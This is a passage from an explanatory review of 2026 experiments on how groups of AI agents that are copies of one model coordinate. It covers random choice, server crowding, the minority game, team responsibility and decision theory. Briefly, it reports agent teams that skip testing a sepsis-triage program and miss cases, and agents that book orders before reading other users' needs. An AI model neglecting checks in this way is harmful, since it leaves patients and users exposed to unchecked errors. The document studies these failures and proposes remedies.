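*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, October 2026) shows how copies can end up sharing a random draw. In its experiment, groups of four copies chose whether to participate in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share that participated and a target of one third. Participating carried no penalty of its own and all four agents had the same objective, so none had a reason to free-ride.

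Each prompt included an irrelevant identifier, a long string of random digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had a different random identifier, the groups' loss was slightly lower than the (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056, expected from separate draws with probability one third. When all four agents saw the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from separate draws. The loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, close to the 0.22 expected from a single shared draw. Both losses were well above the 0.11 that would have resulted if nobody had ever participated.

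Different identifiers don't always help. Some common ones begin with the time of their creation, so those created together start with the same digits. In groups with such identifiers, over 90% of agents participated, because all the strings happened to count as low numbers. When agents with a shared identifier were asked to choose at random and independently of one another, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each agent a private random number was the most reliable remedy. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna participated if and only if that number was below one third.

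Mixing models might not help, because Sol and the Gemini models gave matching answers for the same identifiers more than 90% of the time. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups containing both.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Copies can also crowd together without sharing a random draw, if each is almost certain to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to submit it to one of two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. Server A had recently been out of service and the status report still listed it as unavailable, but every agent saw a record of a successful request there.

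All the Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose A, so six jobs succeeded, three failed and B went unused. Each agent had used the evidence sensibly, but any one of them would have gained by switching to B, where it would have been certain to succeed. At A, its chance was 6/9. The mix is stable when each agent chooses A with probability 0.81, and groups then complete 7.29 jobs on average. If all nine agents choose independently with the same probability, the highest average they can reach is 7.40 jobs, when that probability is 0.74.

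The researchers then added a number to the prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one.

| Jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

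Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini by spreading out the agents within each group. The overall popularity of A hardly changed. Sol's agents chose it 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they didn't. Haiku ignored the numbers unless the prompt included a rule for using them. When the rule was to choose B with a number below 0.22 and A otherwise, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

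Crowding wastes work only when capacity is tight. When only six jobs remained, or when agents had a second chance to submit, all of Haiku's agents still chose A, but the group lost nothing. The agents were failing to coordinate rather than free-riding, because an agent that moved to the idle server would have helped both itself and the group.

### When a stronger model crowds itself out

In the minority game, an odd number of agents choose between two sides at the same time. Those on the less popular side gain 1 and the others lose 1. It is a crowding game rather than a contribution game, because no agent gives anything up to produce a benefit for the group, and joining a side can only hurt the agents already on it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the game to measure how a stronger model's advantage over a weaker one depends on f, the stronger model's share of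 the population.

Suppose that agents running the weaker model lean towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. Agents running the stronger model detect this and choose the opposite side with probability q, which is above one half. On average, each weaker agent adds (1/2 + ε) − (1/2 − ε) = 2ε to the favoured side's lead, and each stronger agent takes away q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The lead per agent is therefore

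2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While this is positive, the favoured side is the more crowded one and the stronger model wins more often. The lead is zero at

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

Above that share, the stronger agents themselves make up the crowd. In a large population, their payoff advantage of 2q − 1 + 2ε becomes a disadvantage of the same size. A model that detects the lean better therefore reaches the reversal at a smaller share and loses more beyond it. The derivation assumes that the stronger agents ignore one another. If they instead split optimally between the two sides, they would keep an advantage of 2ε/f beyond the reversal.

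Chong and his co-authors tested this with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others running the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds.

| Pro agents, out of 11 | Each Pro agent earns | Each Flash-Lite agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

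Estimates of ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 predict that the advantage reverses at a share of 0.14, and the measured advantage disappeared at about 0.13. Six Pro agents trailed the Flash-Lite agents by 0.33, but would have led by 0.36 if they had divided up the sides. A group made up entirely of the stronger model did considerably worse than eleven agents flipping coins, who would lose 0.25 each on average.

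Comparing adjacent rows shows that the first user to switch from Flash-Lite to Pro gains 0.13 per round, but the second loses 0.01 and the third loses 0.03. If users copied whichever model earned more, Pro's share would tend to settle near the reversal point, as in other cases of negative frequency dependence.

This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models, with one to three runs per composition, and the advantage of a single Pro agent is smaller than its standard error. The reversal also doesn't prove that Pro detects which option the crowd favors, because six agents following any shared rule are a majority of the 11 and will usually lose. Giving the Pro agents private random numbers made their choices less alike in two of the three mixed groups with more than one Pro agent, but it didn't restore the advantage, and few choices followed the numbers.

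### Teams in which few agents act

Copies can also all leave the same task undone. This is free-riding only if an agent gains by leaving the task to others.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent to look after their computing jobs overnight. The jobs started automatically and drew on a shared budget that couldn't cover them all, so somebody had to cancel or shrink the less important ones. Any agent could do this to any job. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. On average, 2.6 Sonnet 5 agents acted in a team of four and 1.6 in a team of 16. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole fall.

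Across all team sizes, Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12% of the best possible result, while a single Sonnet 5 agent serving everyone achieved 32%. Agents had some incentive to free-ride, because an agent that cancels its own user's jobs gives something up for the others. But inaction didn't protect a user's jobs, since teams could spend the budget on work that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues didn't measure what an inactive agent's user would have gained or lost if the agent had acted, so the experiment can't rule out free-riding.

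Two of their other tasks give clearer evidence of failed coordination. In one, four agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline that not all of them could meet. Telling Claude Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most worked about as well as adding a team leader. In the other, agents placed group orders and bookings, often before reading messages about what the other users needed. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. Better information would have helped much less if the agents had mainly been holding out for their own users.

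In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict of interest by giving the whole team one project. A manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. Programs built by teams caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

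Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed cases and try to fix them. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The agents failed to coordinate, since none had a separate payoff to protect, although the result resembles a volunteer's dilemma in which no one volunteers. Part of the explanation may be that agents stuck closely to the tasks the manager had given them.

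The 84% may be too high, because the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each program's performance results. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap. There is better evidence for the remedy, which was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and add a written safety specification. This brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. A safety lead works somewhat like the different numbers in the server experiment, because it gives one copy a reason to act that the others don't have.

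### Should an agent treat its copies' choices as fixed?

The gain from contributing, g(j), is the difference in payoff between an agent's two options when everyone else's choices are held fixed. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right comparison when the agent's partners are copies of it. The simplest case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent must decide whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself that faces the same decision and reasons in the same way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) includes this dilemma among the problems that distinguish theories of rational choice.

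Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects. An agent's contribution doesn't cause its copies to contribute, and in the kitchen with r = 3, free-riding earns 0.4 more whatever the copies do, so under this theory the agent should free-ride. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what the agent should expect if it takes them. If the agents are exact copies that all make the same choice, either all contribute and each earns (r − 1)c, or none do and each earns nothing. Contributing is then better whenever r exceeds 1, and in the kitchen it earns each agent 2 more than free-riding.

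A defender of the causal view can reply that an agent's contribution is evidence that its copies will contribute but doesn't cause them to. If the other four housemates are going to clean, a free-rider earns 2.4 and a fifth cleaner only 2. A defender of the evidential view can answer that an exact copy will never free-ride alone, and that five copies who all follow the causal argument earn nothing. Functional decision theory also recommends contributing, but on the grounds that the copies' choices are outputs of one decision procedure and so are logically linked, not merely correlated. The dispute is over whether an agent may reason as if it were choosing for all its copies when it physically controls only its own action.

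A developer who sets one policy for every copy causes all the copies' choices, so under either theory the right comparison is between all copies contributing and none contributing.

Most agents will be similar but not identical. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models this with a probability, called s here, that another agent would switch its choice along with the first. In the linear game, contributing earns an agent more than free-riding if s exceeds the threshold for assortment, which is one sixth in the kitchen example. The thresholds are the same because in both cases a contributor can expect more contributors around it than a free-rider can. But assortment describes how groups actually form, while an agent has to rely on its estimate of s, and if that estimate is wrong, contributing may lose it money.

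Copies may also share a group with agents that free-ride. Exact copies gain by contributing together if there are enough of them to meet Schelling's threshold, the smallest number of contributors who gain even if no one else contributes. In the kitchen example, that number is two. Selection within the group still favours the free-riders.

When a good needs only one volunteer, copies can do better than all volunteering or all free-riding if each volunteers with the same probability and draws independently. In the volunteer's dilemma with b = 4 and c = 1, twenty copies earn 3 each if they all volunteer. Their best common probability of volunteering is 21%, which leaves a 1% chance that nobody volunteers and earns each copy 3.75 on average. This is three times the probability at the stable mix, because it maximises the copies' combined payoff. If the others volunteered at this rate, an agent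 that treated their choices as fixed would free-ride.

Language models also disagree about the question. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on the grounds that it couldn't control the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Models that cooperated usually justified it by their own payoff rather than the good of the group. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a public goods game with more than two players.

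Telling a model that it is playing against itself doesn't consistently raise or lower its contributions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told four models that they were playing a two-player public goods game against themselves, although the partner was really a different model. When the researchers asked both players to prioritise collective welfare, all four models contributed less than when they were told they were facing "another AI agent". When the researchers asked both to maximise their own payoff, all four contributed more, by 2 to 3 points out of 10. (The paper's text describes a fall in both cases, but its table shows a rise in the second.) Most of these differences shrank to less than a point when the researchers reworded the prompt and stopped repeating the partner's name every round.

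A model may also act on a similarity that doesn't exist. In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent that contributes because of such a score has no reason to expect its partner to do the same.
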